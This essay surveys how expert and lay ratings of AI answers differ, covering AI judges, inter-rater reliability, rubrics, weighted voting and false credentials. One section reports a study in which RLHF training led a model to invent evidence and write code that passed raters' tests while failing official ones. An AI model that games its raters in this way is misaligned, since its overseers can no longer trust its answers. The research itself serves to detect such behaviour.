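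Neither AI judge had written the replies it was scoring, which avoids the well-known bias of models towards their own output. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, who found that more capable models showed this bias as much as weaker ones did, and sometimes more. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that judges from other companies can still have the same blind spots as the model they are judging.

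AI judges did less well when the research group Epoch AI tested models on its own everyday work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and that the models preferred their own output to better human work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) lists graphic design and planning research projects among the tasks, and reports that the leading models earned about two thirds of the available marks in an earlier round.

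These results may conflict less than they seem to. A clinical psychologist had helped to write the emotional-support form, so the AI judges had precise criteria to apply. Someone comparing two research plans has to know what a good plan looks like, and much of that knowledge isn't written down. AI judges may therefore be useful for applying an expert's criteria to thousands of answers, but not for working out what the criteria should be. If so, experts are still necessary, but more to write the form than to rate the answers.

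### Answers that learn to persuade

Training on human approval can make errors harder to see. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge a model's answers from before and after the model was trained this way. In one task, the model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a computer program. The table shows how often people accepted wrong answers.

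| Task | Before training | After training | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, with a reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
| Passage questions, with a general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

People approved of the model's answers more often after training, although the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. On the passage questions, the model got better at inventing evidence and at keeping its argument consistent. Its programs became harder to read, and its wrong programs more often passed the tests that raters tended to write. In one example, the newly trained model's program passed every test the rater had thought of but only 27% of the official tests, compared with 58% for the earlier model's program.

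In a pilot study, Wen and colleagues noticed that people mostly judge a program by trying a couple of simple tests. So they based the programming reward on whether a program passed the two easiest official tests, rather than directly on human ratings. This simulated rater agreed with real people (a correlation of 0.59) nearly as well as they agreed with one another (0.63).

Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all with experience in Python, judged the programs, so some relevant training didn't protect them. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the raters' skill, so the study doesn't show whether more training would have. They also didn't vary the time limit, which was ten minutes for a program and three for a passage of several thousand words. The official answers to the passage questions came from groups of three to five readers with no time limit, so time may have mattered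 more than any qualification.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a more serious objection. They examined the code and found that it cut passages to roughly a tenth of their average length during training. In about 87% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the passage. Because the model being trained often couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't have recognised it, training could reward little besides persuasion.

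Chandna and colleagues then reran one of the three set-ups with the full passages, a newer model and an instruction to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose as the answers got worse. When they restored the short passages but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, though reward and accuracy no longer moved in opposite directions. They didn't repeat the human ratings. They accept that training on approval creates an incentive for models to mislead people, and say this has already happened in products that learned from users' feedback.

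The rises of 24 and 18 points are thus poor estimates of what ordinary training does. Wen's team told the critics that it had deliberately limited the reward model's information, because real raters often work without the full facts. If so, the disputed set-up is a fair model of raters who can judge how convincing an argument sounds but can't tell whether it is true. A lay rater reading a confident answer about an obscure drug is sometimes in that position, and a pharmacist who doesn't know the drug may be too, unless she looks it up.

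Raters can't always make up for a lack of expertise by looking things up. In 2023 David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a set of difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They designed it so that skilled people from other fields would usually fail even with free use of the web, while people trained in the subject would do much better. Raters from other fields might cope better than GPQA suggests, because they usually compare only two answers, often with explanations, whereas each GPQA question offers four answers without reasoning. But the explanations might also make these raters easier to fool, because an explanation can be wrong in a way that only an expert in the subject would notice.

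### Fiction and differences of taste

Experts and lay raters can also disagree because their tastes differ, rather than because lay raters missed an error, and fiction is the clearest case. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared short excerpts by AI models and by graduates of leading American writing programmes. Each excerpt imitated one of 50 well-known authors, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. The readers were 28 people with writing degrees and 516 college-educated members of the public. They saw one human and one AI excerpt at a time, without knowing which was which, and chose which was closer to the author's style and which was better written.

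The researchers tested two kinds of AI text. For prompted text, they gave the models the same instructions as the human writers. For fine-tuned text, they trained ChatGPT further on the complete works of the author it was to imitate. The table shows roughly how often raters chose the AI excerpt. The percentages for prompted text are converted from the study's odds ratios.

| AI text and question | Readers with writing degrees | General readers |
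|---|---|---|
| Prompted, closer in style | 29% | 51% |
| Prompted, better written | 27% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned, closer in style | 74% | 80% |
| Fine-tuned, better written | 58% | 70% |

When the AI was only prompted, readers with writing degrees preferred the human writing by a wide margin, while general readers thought the AI wrote slightly better. A developer training on these choices would have received opposite signals from the two groups. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI, so the readers with degrees had no fixed objection to machine-written text. Clichés accounted for about a sixth of their tendency to mark down text that a detector could recognise as AI-written, and for almost none of it after fine-tuning.

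The readers with writing degrees also agreed with each other more than the general readers did. On the quality of prompted text, their kappa was 0.41, compared with 0.08 for the general readers. In this case, one general reader's choice was a poor guide to another's. The general readers' slight overall preference for AI text is real, but it is an average of many people who liked different things.

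Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, treat such differences as information about readers rather than noise to remove. They combined five earlier datasets, with 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and estimated which features of a text best predicted each person's choices. The readers fell into two groups. One group, mostly lay readers, cared more about readability and rich vocabulary, while the other, mostly experts, gave more weight to how the themes developed, how varied the rhetoric was and how feeling rose and fell. Each dataset drew on one kind of reader, so the experts and lay readers were mostly judging different stories, and some of the contrast may come from the stories rather than the readers.

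It would be odd to call a general reader mistaken for enjoying a story, but whether an excerpt sounds like Han Kang is closer to a question of fact, and someone who has never read her is badly placed to answer it. General readers chose the prompted text 51% of the time, with little agreement among them, which is about what guessing would produce. They chose the fine-tuned text 80% of the time, so they weren't merely guessing there.

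The readers with writing degrees could also be wrong. They had written the human excerpts, and although nobody judged their own work, people from the same few programmes may have learned to admire the same kind of prose. As with the wound experts, their agreement may partly reflect a shared education. If a developer wants to please the reading public, these readers are only a small and unusual part of it.

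One rough way to tell an error from a preference is to show people what they missed and see whether they change their minds. A lay rater who learns that an answer leaves out a dangerous interaction will nearly always withdraw her vote. A man who learns that a chatbot just echoed his view of his sister may or may not withdraw his. A reader who learns that a story is full of clichés may well still like it, in which case the expert noticed something that doesn't matter to him. Developers could run this test cheaply by letting raters see one another's reasons and vote again, which would separate the cases where experts should correct lay raters from those where they only differ.

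### What the model learns from each group

What raters overlook matters to a developer only if it changes the trained model, and that depends on what they do when they overlook it. Take a well-documented drug interaction and two answers, one of which leaves out the warning. Suppose that raters who notice the omission choose the safer answer 80% of the time, and that a share $m$ of raters don't notice. If those who don't notice choose at random, the safer answer gets this share of the votes:

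$$0.8(1-m) + 0.5m = 0.8 - 0.3m$$

It never loses its majority, because the share can't fall below one half. But if the raters who miss the omission are drawn to the friendlier answer and choose the safer one only 20% of the time, its share is

$$0.8(1-m) + 0.2m = 0.8 - 0.6m$$

and it loses once more than half of the raters miss the warning. With $m$ at 60%, the Bradley-Terry formula puts the safer answer 0.49 points ahead in the first case and 0.24 points behind in the second. Careless lay raters weaken the lesson, whereas lay raters who all lean the same way can reverse it. The users' liking for long answers and the lay raters' indifference to endorsement are worrying for this reason, more than for the number of individual votes they spoil.

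Wen and colleagues provide some evidence that better judgements lead to a better model. When they trained their model on whether its answers were actually correct, instead of on an imitation of human approval, it became more accurate and its wrong answers misled people far less often. However, this compares a perfect judge with a flawed one, and real experts also make mistakes.

Wang and colleagues show how much the choice of ratings can matter. They trained the same Llama model against three reward models and tested each result on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts. The model scored 62.4 before this training. It scored 87.0 after training with a reward model built from their English comparisons, 80.7 with an older reward model and 69.8 with one built from comparisons in other languages. But the reward models learned from different questions and languages, and the training prompts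 also differed, so we can't use the 17-point gap between the best and worst results to compare experts with lay raters.

A proper test would train two copies of one model on ratings of the same answers, using experts' ratings for one copy and lay raters' for the other. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment, though AI companies may well have run some privately. It is the most important comparison for deciding how much weight to give each group's ratings. Without it, a developer has to guess how much the errors that experts catch would persist in the finished model, since training could reduce them or make them worse.

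MultiPref already has two expert votes and two crowdworker votes on every comparison, so a researcher could start by training one model on the expert votes and another on the crowdworker votes. Deciding who tests the models would be harder, because experts would tend to favour the one trained on expert votes and lay raters would tend to favour the other. The test would therefore need questions whose answers can be established independently, even if only at great expense.

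It would also help to train a third model on ratings from lay raters who had as much time as the experts and the same reference works. If that model matched the experts' model, a developer could spend its money on giving lay raters more time and a good drug database. Comparing equal numbers of ratings would still favor the experts, because an hour of a specialist's time can cost as much as many hours of lay raters' time. A fair comparison would therefore include a version in which both groups cost the same.

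## How far experts agree with one another about AI answers

Giving experts more weight assumes that they mostly vote the same way. Suppose the developer in the drug case hires a second pharmacist, and she votes for B. If each pharmacist counts $w$ and each of the three lay raters counts 1, A gets $w$ points and B gets $w+3$. The pharmacists' votes cancel out, so B wins however large $w$ is. In training, the best-fitting probability of preferring A becomes $w/(2w+3)$, which approaches 50% as $w$ grows, so a higher weight only pushes the reward model towards scoring the answers as equally good. How much the extra weight helps therefore depends on how often experts disagree, and why.

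### Measuring agreement

Inter-rater reliability is how far different raters give the same item the same rating. As with the Chatbot Arena votes, some agreement is only chance. Suppose two pharmacists each check 100 answers and each marks 90 as safe and 10 as unsafe. They agree on 90 answers, which sounds excellent, but they have only five unsafe answers in common. If they had handed out their marks at random, they would still have agreed on about 82. Kappa corrects for this:

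$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}} = \frac{0.90-0.82}{1-0.82} \approx 0.44$$

Physicians in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) agreed 84% of the time on whether AI answers were correct, but their average kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that can be used with more than two raters.

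For scores on a scale, researchers often use an intraclass correlation (ICC), roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers. If one pharmacist scores four answers 5, 4, 3 and 2, and a harsher colleague scores them 4, 3, 2 and 1, they rank the answers identically, but the usual version of the ICC is only 0.77. If the colleague instead gives 4, 5, 2 and 3, the ICC is 0.67, and the two disagree about which of the first two answers is better. Training on comparisons uses only the order of two answers, so it removes a constant difference in harshness but not disagreements about the order.

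### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

The three psychiatrists who judged by such different standards produced some of the lowest reliability figures in this field. Jafari and colleagues wrote messages from imaginary users with problems such as depression, psychosis and ADHD, and collected 360 replies from four AI models. The psychiatrists practised together with the scoring guide for 90 minutes. They then scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it.

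The table gives the ICC for a single psychiatrist. A common rule of thumb calls anything below 0.40 poor and anything from 0.75 excellent. If a single rater's reliability is $\rho$, the average of $k$ similar raters has a reliability of

$$R_k = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

so the last column shows how many psychiatrists a developer would have to average to reach 0.75.

| Factor | ICC for one psychiatrist | Psychiatrists needed for 0.75 |
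|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 32 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 16 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 14 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 12 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 12 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 9 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 8 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 8 |

If 32 psychiatrists were hired, another 32 like them would produce nearly the same average rating on boundaries, but that average would still be a compromise between different standards.

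Jafari and colleagues report that the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a bad reply could do the most damage. Scores differed from the raters' mean by an average of 0.60 points for replies about suicide and 0.57 for self-harm, compared with 0.46 for ADHD, though the average was slightly higher, at just over 0.60, for replies that might reinforce hallucinations. The gap between suicide and ADHD is probably real, but it is only about 0.14 points on a five-point scale.

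The boundaries factor measured how clearly a reply acknowledged an AI model's limits. The strictest psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. The most lenient gave 170 replies a 4, and the strictest gave 163 of those a 2. In interviews afterwards, the strict psychiatrist said a reply earned a high score only if it reminded the user they were talking to an AI, not a professional. The lenient one was satisfied if the reply didn't pretend to be therapy and suggested professional help.

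Both policies are defensible, but the scoring guide did not specify which one to apply. If it had included separate questions on whether the reply was identified as coming from an AI and whether it recommended professional help, both psychiatrists could have given the same answers, and the developer could have decided how much each behaviour mattered.

Some of the low figures may have a simpler cause, since an ICC falls when the items hardly differ, and a rater who gives nearly everything a 2 adds almost no information about which replies are better. The evidence for a consistently strict outlook is also less clear, because Jafari and colleagues describe their harm scales in one place as running from worst to best and in another as rising with the amount of harm. The strict psychiatrist's averages of 4.73 and 4.78 on those scales could therefore mean that the psychiatrist saw a great deal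 of harm or hardly any.

The study also had only three raters, one for each outlook, so a personal quirk could be mistaken for a school of thought. The researchers deliberately chose psychiatrists with different specialities and theoretical backgrounds, and all three had trained in the United States. None of them scored the same reply twice, so it is unclear how consistently each applied their own standard. Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof and ask for larger panels to repeat it.

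### Clinicians who mostly agreed

Other clinicians have agreed much better on a closely related task. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) tested VERA-MH, a safety test for chatbots that talk to people at risk of suicide. Six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations on five dimensions, three clinicians to a conversation, using a form that defined each of its 30 items. Their alpha was 0.77, and any two clinicians' ratings matched about 83% of the time. In *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), which describes an earlier version of the test, clinicians' ratings matched only 36% to 48% of the time, depending on the dimension.

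Much of the improvement probably came from the form and the training, although the conversations changed too. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company behind the test, and received feedback on their agreement after every 30 conversations. The form also settles the question that divided the psychiatrists, because it assigns a middle rating, "suboptimal but low potential for harm", to a chatbot that fails to remind the user that it is an AI. High agreement then means that clinicians can apply a standard they were given, which they might not have chosen themselves.

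Even so, when two clinicians disagreed, most often one gave the best rating and the other gave the worst. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of chatbot conversations with adolescents, clinicians reached an alpha of only 0.55 after two practice sessions. Their disagreements were often about whether a criterion applied at all.

Agreement also varies with what experts are judging. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), five experts scored treatment recommendations, and the averages of their scores had ICCs from 0.75 to 0.94. Reversing the formula above gives a single expert's ICC as about 0.76 for the Western diagnosis, but only 0.37 for instructions on how to take the medicine. Both are higher than all eight of the psychiatrists' figures.

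### Why a fixed weight per physician corrects little

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of AI answers to health questions, offers a far larger sample than any of these panels. Physicians wrote criteria for good answers, such as recommending emergency care when the symptoms call for it. To check the automated grading, physicians also judged whether an answer met a given criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. When physicians judged the same answer on the same criterion, they disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

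Borgohain and Mariathas divided the variance in the judgements, a measure of how much they differ, into three parts. Differences in how readily physicians say "met" accounted for only 2.4%. The criterion accounted for 15.8%, and the individual case for the remaining 81.8%.

Part of that 81.8% comes from differences between the answers rather than disagreement, because some answers meet a criterion that others fail, and physicians often agree about which. If two physicians disagree 22% of the time, the variance between them on a single case averages half of that, or 0.11, out of a total variance of 0.18. By this rough calculation, disagreement over the same case makes up about three fifths of all the variance, and differences in leniency explain only about 4% of that disagreement.

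Giving a physician a fixed weight assumes that their judgement is equally reliable on every case, so it works best when the same physicians are repeatedly wrong. In these data, a physician who was stricter than a colleague on one answer was often more lenient on the next. Only two physicians had judged the answer in 94% of cases, so unequal weights would let the one with more weight win every disagreement, even when the other was right. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven physicians with the most unusual pass rates, disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

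The 2.4% doesn't show that physicians are equally accurate, because equally lenient physicians can differ in accuracy. Physicians judged that answers met the criteria 77% of the time. A physician who passed exactly the right 77% would be as lenient as one who passed 77% at random, but the second would be right only about 65% of the time. A good track record could therefore still identify a physician who deserves more weight. HealthBench can't show which physicians are more accurate because nobody has an independent answer key for these judgements.

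Research on medical exams suggests that a person's accuracy also varies from case to case. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of 6,342 medical students in which about 80% of the error variance lay in individual questions, and older work in which doctors' success on one case didn't predict success on the next. If that holds for rating, a developer needs a long track record to judge a physician's accuracy, and even a high overall score may be a poor guide to how well the physician will rate the next answer.

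An obvious refinement is to give physicians' judgements more weight within their own specialty. Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians disagreed less on questions in their specialty, but the test was weak because they had to infer each physician's specialty. A language model sorted the questions by field, and they based the inference on the questions each physician had received. On average, the inferred specialty covered only 42% of a physician's questions. Even if specialists disagree with colleagues as often as other physicians do, they may be right more often.

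### Experts who change their own minds

Disagreement between two experts is hard to interpret without knowing how often each would give a different judgement if asked again. Lin and colleagues provide a little evidence on this from a study in which nine experts, three of them language-technology researchers and six from the IT industry, scored business proposals that AI systems had developed from patents. About three months later, experts scored some of the proposals again. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 37.5% rose by a point and 25% fell by a point. All three percentages are multiples of 12.5%, or one eighth, which would fit a very small sample, so the exact figures deserve little trust.

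The same study casts doubt on how well experts can explain their standards. Lin and colleagues adjusted a small Llama model to imitate each expert's scores, first using only the expert's professional background and then adding the criteria the expert claimed to use. Adding the criteria made the imitation worse for seven of the nine experts and better for one. The experts wrote the criteria after the original scoring, so some may have described a tidier method than the one they followed. But a larger model might have used the criteria better.

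The model also matched the experts' scores much more often on some criteria than on others, giving exactly the same score about 36% of the time on technical validity but only 4% of the time on innovativeness. A reader can assess much of the technical case from the proposal itself, but must know what else exists to decide whether an idea is new. Two experts with different knowledge of the market could therefore disagree about novelty even if they share the same values.

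### Rubrics that experts write and models apply

A rubric is a list of criteria for scoring an answer. Developers increasingly have experts write rubrics and use AI models to apply them, in training as well as testing. In HealthBench, each criterion is worth from −10 to +10 points, and a model checks whether an answer meets it. The score is the total for the criteria met, divided by the maximum possible total.

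For the drug question, a pharmacist might give 8 points for warning against the combination without a doctor's advice, 4 for asking about other medicines, and −9 for calling the combination safe for everyone. An answer that gives only the warning scores 8 out of 12, or 67%, and gets no points for friendliness unless someone writes a criterion for it. The rubric shows why the answer got that score, and the developer can apply the pharmacist's knowledge to thousands of answers without asking her again.

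Experts can disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion, even when the criteria are detailed. In *JHealthBench-L*, a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), two physicians judged the same answers against detailed criteria and agreed 75.6% of the time (kappa 0.51). Rubrics also contain local assumptions, such as which number to call in an emergency. Replacing straight translations with adapted criteria changed the verdict for 17.7% of the modified criteria, compared with 7.3% when the grading model graded again.

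The greater danger is an error that no criterion covers. If the answer to the drug question gives the right warning but recommends ten times the proper dose, it still scores 67%, because no criterion mentions the dose. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Rubrics Fail* by planting single medical errors in otherwise unchanged answers. On HealthBench, the most common result was an unchanged score. With ties counted as half a win, the original answer beat the damaged one 59.9% of the time, where 50% is chance.

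Clinicians reviewed a sample of the planted errors and judged in 80% of their reviews that the error could change a diagnosis or treatment. They strongly agreed that wrong doses and thresholds mattered, yet the rubrics were especially poor at detecting those errors. Rubrics worked better when a criterion named the exact fact the error had changed. Checking each claim against the web found many of the errors that rubrics had missed, but it also flagged 55% of the original answers, some of which may have contained real mistakes.

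In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 practising attorneys judged legal documents that an AI model had written at three levels of quality, either by scoring them against expert-written rubrics or by picking the better of two. Attorneys picked the higher-quality document 67% of the time, while individual rubric scores were higher for it 54% of the time. Picking also took less than half as long as scoring. When combined, the attorneys' choices closely matched the order of the three levels (a correlation of 0.91), while their rubric scores barely did (0.15). On about three quarters of the rubric criteria, documents of different quality earned the same points.

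Experts may therefore recognise qualities that their rubrics leave out, which is a problem for any plan to use experts only to write rubrics. But the better documents were usually longer, and when Yang and colleagues reversed the lengths in 300 comparisons, they estimated that about two thirds of the attorneys' advantage over chance was associated with length. They point out that a more thorough legal document may need to be longer, so this isn't necessarily bias.

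Giving a rubric to an AI model makes the scoring more consistent but not necessarily closer to the experts' scores. Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, compared four AI graders with 15 counselling experts on 18 simulated sessions. All four graders rated overall quality at least 1.17 points higher than the experts on a five-point scale, and those with the most consistent scores across runs weren't reliably closer to the panel. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that rewording rubrics for clarity made AI graders agree more with one another, but no more with people.

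### Noise or legitimate difference

Averaging suits noise but not differences between reasonable standards, and the statistical methods that estimate reliability from votes mostly assume one true preference.

The attorneys' comparisons are good evidence of noise. About 17 attorneys compared each pair of quality levels on each task. If each is right 67% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority should be right about 93% of the time, which fits the nearly perfect combined ranking. Experts are also inconsistent with themselves, which is further evidence of noise. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies with borderline abnormalities and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Two pathologists are unlikely to agree with each other more often than each agrees with herself.

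The psychiatrists' scores on boundaries are better evidence for different standards. Random error wouldn't put one psychiatrist two points below another on 163 of 170 replies, and each could explain the rule they had used. The same form can also contain both legitimate differences and plain mistakes. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), a paper on judging AI-written medical notes, separates the two. If two clinicians disagree about whether a note keeps an instruction to seek emergency care, one of them has made a mistake. The paper allows for defensible disagreement about whether a note is complete enough.

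HealthBench also points to a third cause, that raters often lack information about the patient. In a separate exercise, physicians labelled questions by whether something important was missing or unclear, or whether medicine had no settled answer.

| Type of question | Cases in which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| No particular uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical ambiguity | 13.4% |
| Missing or unclear information | 28.0% |

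Missing information more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while medical ambiguity made no detectable difference. One of the psychiatrists explained that raters have to imagine who is receiving the answer, and may imagine different people. In the drug case, the two pharmacists could agree about the medicine and still vote differently if one pictured a healthy woman of 30 and the other a woman of 80 with failing kidneys.

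More surprisingly, medical ambiguity didn't matter. Physicians may broadly agree on how to answer an unsettled question, such as by admitting that the evidence is thin. But they were judging answers against criteria that other physicians had already written, so much of the argument about what a good answer should do may have taken place when those criteria were written. Two pharmacists choosing freely between A and B would have no such criteria. The labels also explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so supplying the missing facts would probably leave most of the disagreement.

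A developer can test which cause explains the disagreement in its own data. It could tell both pharmacists the woman's age, doses and kidney function, and see whether they still disagree. It could also show them the same two answers a month later, without reminding them how they voted. If they disagree even with these details, and each votes the same way both times, they probably differ in what they know or in how much risk they accept, and asking for their reasons should show which. Borgohain and Mariathas put repeat judgements at the top of their list for future research, because no physician in the HealthBench data judged the same case twice.

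## How much weight a claimed or a verified credential can justify

The pharmacist's weight should depend on how often she is right, how often the lay raters are right, and whether she is really a pharmacist. Nobody has measured any of this for disputed drug questions, so anyone setting a weight has to assume some numbers and see how much the weight changes when those numbers change.

### The best weight for independent raters

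The logarithmic formula for the best weight comes from a short argument about probabilities. Start with even odds between A and B, and suppose that the pharmacist picks the better answer with probability $p_E$ and each lay rater with probability $p_L$, whichever answer is better. If A is better, the four votes mean that the pharmacist was right and all three lay raters were wrong. If B is better, she was wrong and they were all right. Dividing the probability of the first by the probability of the second gives the odds that A is better:

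$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{votes})}{P(B \mid \text{votes})} = \frac{p_E}{1-p_E} \times \left(\frac{1-p_L}{p_L}\right)^3$$

Each vote for A multiplies the odds by that rater's $p/(1-p)$, and each vote for B divides the odds by it. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each rater adds a weight of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ to the side they voted for, and the side with the larger total is more likely to be right. No other way of counting the votes makes fewer mistakes on average. Nitzan and Paroush published this result in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982) for groups whose members share the same objectives but differ in ability. Machine-learning researchers still use it to combine experts' votes, for example in *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025).

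The pharmacist's 85% track record came from settled questions, so she may be less accurate on disputed ones. If she is right 70% of the time on those, her weight is 0.85. If each lay rater is right 65% of the time, their combined weight is 1.86 and B wins. If each is right 55% of the time, it is 0.60 and A wins. The result switches when lay accuracy reaches 57%, so an error of a few percentage points in estimating lay accuracy could decide which answer the model learns.

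A rough version of the formula needs no logarithms. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, use $p - \tfrac{1}{2}$ as the weight when they have little data on each person. The pharmacist is 20 points better than chance, so three lay raters outvote her if each is more than about 6.7 points better than chance, which puts the switch at about 56.7% accuracy.

Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, point out that the best weight for a person's vote doesn't depend on who else is in the group, but that person's influence on the decision does. They also show that very different weights can produce identical decisions. In the drug case, if each lay rater's vote counts as 1, only three voting rules are possible, apart from ties. The table shows how often each rule picks the better answer on such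 questions if the pharmacist is right 70% of the time and everyone's mistakes are independent.

| Pharmacist's weight | Who decides | Lay raters right 55% of the time | Lay raters right 65% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | The lay majority | 57.5% | 71.8% |
| Between 1 and 3 | The pharmacist, unless all three lay raters oppose her | 68.6% | 75.2% |
| Above 3 | The pharmacist | 70.0% | 70.0% |

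A developer who has little idea how accurate the lay raters are could reasonably give the pharmacist's vote a weight of 2. Compared with letting her decide everything, this lowers accuracy by 5 points if the lay raters are guessing and by 1.4 points if they are right 55% of the time, but raises it by 5.2 points if they are right 65% of the time. With this weight, the pharmacist still loses the vote on the two drugs, because all three lay raters opposed her.

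Weights help more when a panel contains several experts who are much better than everyone else. In one of Shapley and Grofman's examples, two people are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. An equal vote is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than asking either expert alone. Weighting the votes raises accuracy to 92.7%, because the two experts decide when they agree and the others break the tie when they don't.

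The formula treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, although telling someone that a dangerous combination is safe is worse than giving a needless warning. With lay raters at 65%, the four votes leave a 27% chance that A is the better answer. If false reassurance is more than about 2.7 times as bad as a needless warning, the developer should choose A anyway. HumanSignal's *Why some training data needs subject-matter experts, not annotators* treats such unequal consequences as a sign that a task needs experts. That may be a good reason to hire them, but not to raise the pharmacist's weight. If she had voted for the reassuring answer and the lay raters for the warning, a higher weight would have made the dangerous mistake more likely.

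Nitzan and Paroush's result is also about combining votes, and a developer who uses the same weights to scale the training loss gets slightly different probabilities. If lay raters are right 55% of the time, the loss is smallest when the model predicts a 58% chance that A is preferred, while the votes imply a 56% chance that A is better. If lay raters are right 65% of the time, the figures are 31% and 27%. The gap can be much larger on large panels. If 60 of 100 lay raters prefer B and each is right 55% of the time, there is a 98% chance that B is better, but the loss is smallest when the model predicts 60% for B.

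### Mistakes that lay raters share

The lay raters' total of 1.86 depends on their three votes being independent evidence. Berend and Kontorovich call independence the formula's only truly restrictive assumption, since a developer can easily adjust the formula if one answer is more likely from the start.

Shapley and Grofman suggest sorting people into blocs whose members make related mistakes, estimating how accurate each bloc is as a whole, and giving each bloc a single weight. If the three lay raters always vote together, they amount to one rater who is right 65% of the time. Their combined weight falls to 0.62, and the pharmacist outweighs them.

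Real raters are probably somewhere in between. Suppose all three lay raters respond to the same cue on some questions, such as a reassuring tone, and cast the same vote, which is right 65% of the time. On the rest, they judge separately with the same accuracy. If they follow the cue on a quarter of the questions, a unanimous lay vote has a weight of 1.12. If they follow it on half, the weight is 0.86, almost exactly the pharmacist's. Each lay rater is as accurate as before, but the developer learns less from their agreement.

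Three pharmacists who all rely on the same outdated reference book together deserve little more weight than one of them on anything they took from it.

### When some of the pharmacists are impostors

Suppose that the pharmacist only ticked a box saying that she was one. Assume again that lay raters are right 55% of the time and genuine pharmacists 70%, and that people who falsely claim to be pharmacists are no better than lay raters. If a share $f$ of such claims is false, the average claimant is right with probability

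$$p = 0.70(1-f) + 0.55f = 0.70 - 0.15f$$

If 30% of the claims are false, a claimant's expected accuracy is 65.5% and her weight is 0.64, still above the lay raters' 0.60. Her weight falls below theirs once about 36% of the claims are false, and at 40% it is 0.58. Impostors might also be worse than ordinary lay raters, since someone who lies to get the job may not take much care over it. If they choose at random, the threshold drops to 27%.

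The accuracy lost to false claims equals the share of claims that are false multiplied by the gap in accuracy between experts and lay raters. If experts are right 70% of the time and lay raters 65%, then 40% false claims lower accuracy by two points. They don't change the result in the drug case, because those lay raters would outvote even a genuine pharmacist. If pharmacists are right 85% of the time and lay raters 55%, the same share of false claims lowers a claimant's accuracy from 85% to 73% and her weight from 1.73 to 0.99. She would still win the vote, but a developer who followed her would be wrong almost twice as often as one who followed a verified pharmacist. Verification is therefore most useful in subjects where lay raters do little better than chance and qualified people do much better.

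False claims also matter more for rare credentials. Chandler and Paolacci (2017) make this point about research participants in *Lie for a Dime*. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 1% of the people on a platform are pharmacists and that 2% of everyone else would falsely claim to be one. Two thirds of the claimed pharmacists would then be impostors, even though nearly everybody is honest. Only about six in every thousand non-pharmacists would have to lie for impostors to make up 36% of the claimed pharmacists, the share at which the claimant loses.

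### How often people misstate what they are

Chandler and Paolacci ran four studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. A substantial number of participants misreported details such as their demographics or the products they owned to qualify. Some did so when the study stated its requirements, and others worked out what to say after an earlier exclusion. A rater whom a developer rejects for lacking a chemistry degree may likewise learn to claim one.

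The closest evidence to rating AI answers comes from a study that recruited programmers. In *Software Engineering User Study Recruitment on Prolific*, Reid, Wagner and colleagues (2022) used Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants, to recruit people who had told the platform they could program. A third gave survey answers that contradicted their profiles. After removing them and a few careless respondents, the researchers had 206 people who said they programmed in Node.js, a common tool for running JavaScript. Only 55 of them (27%) correctly answered all seven questions about code, the last of which asked them to run a short program and report its output.

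Some of the 151 who failed may have been real programmers who made a mistake on one question, so the share of false claims was probably lower than 73%. Only 47% of the people who passed worked in a software-related industry, so verifying programmers by requiring such a job would have excluded more than half of them.

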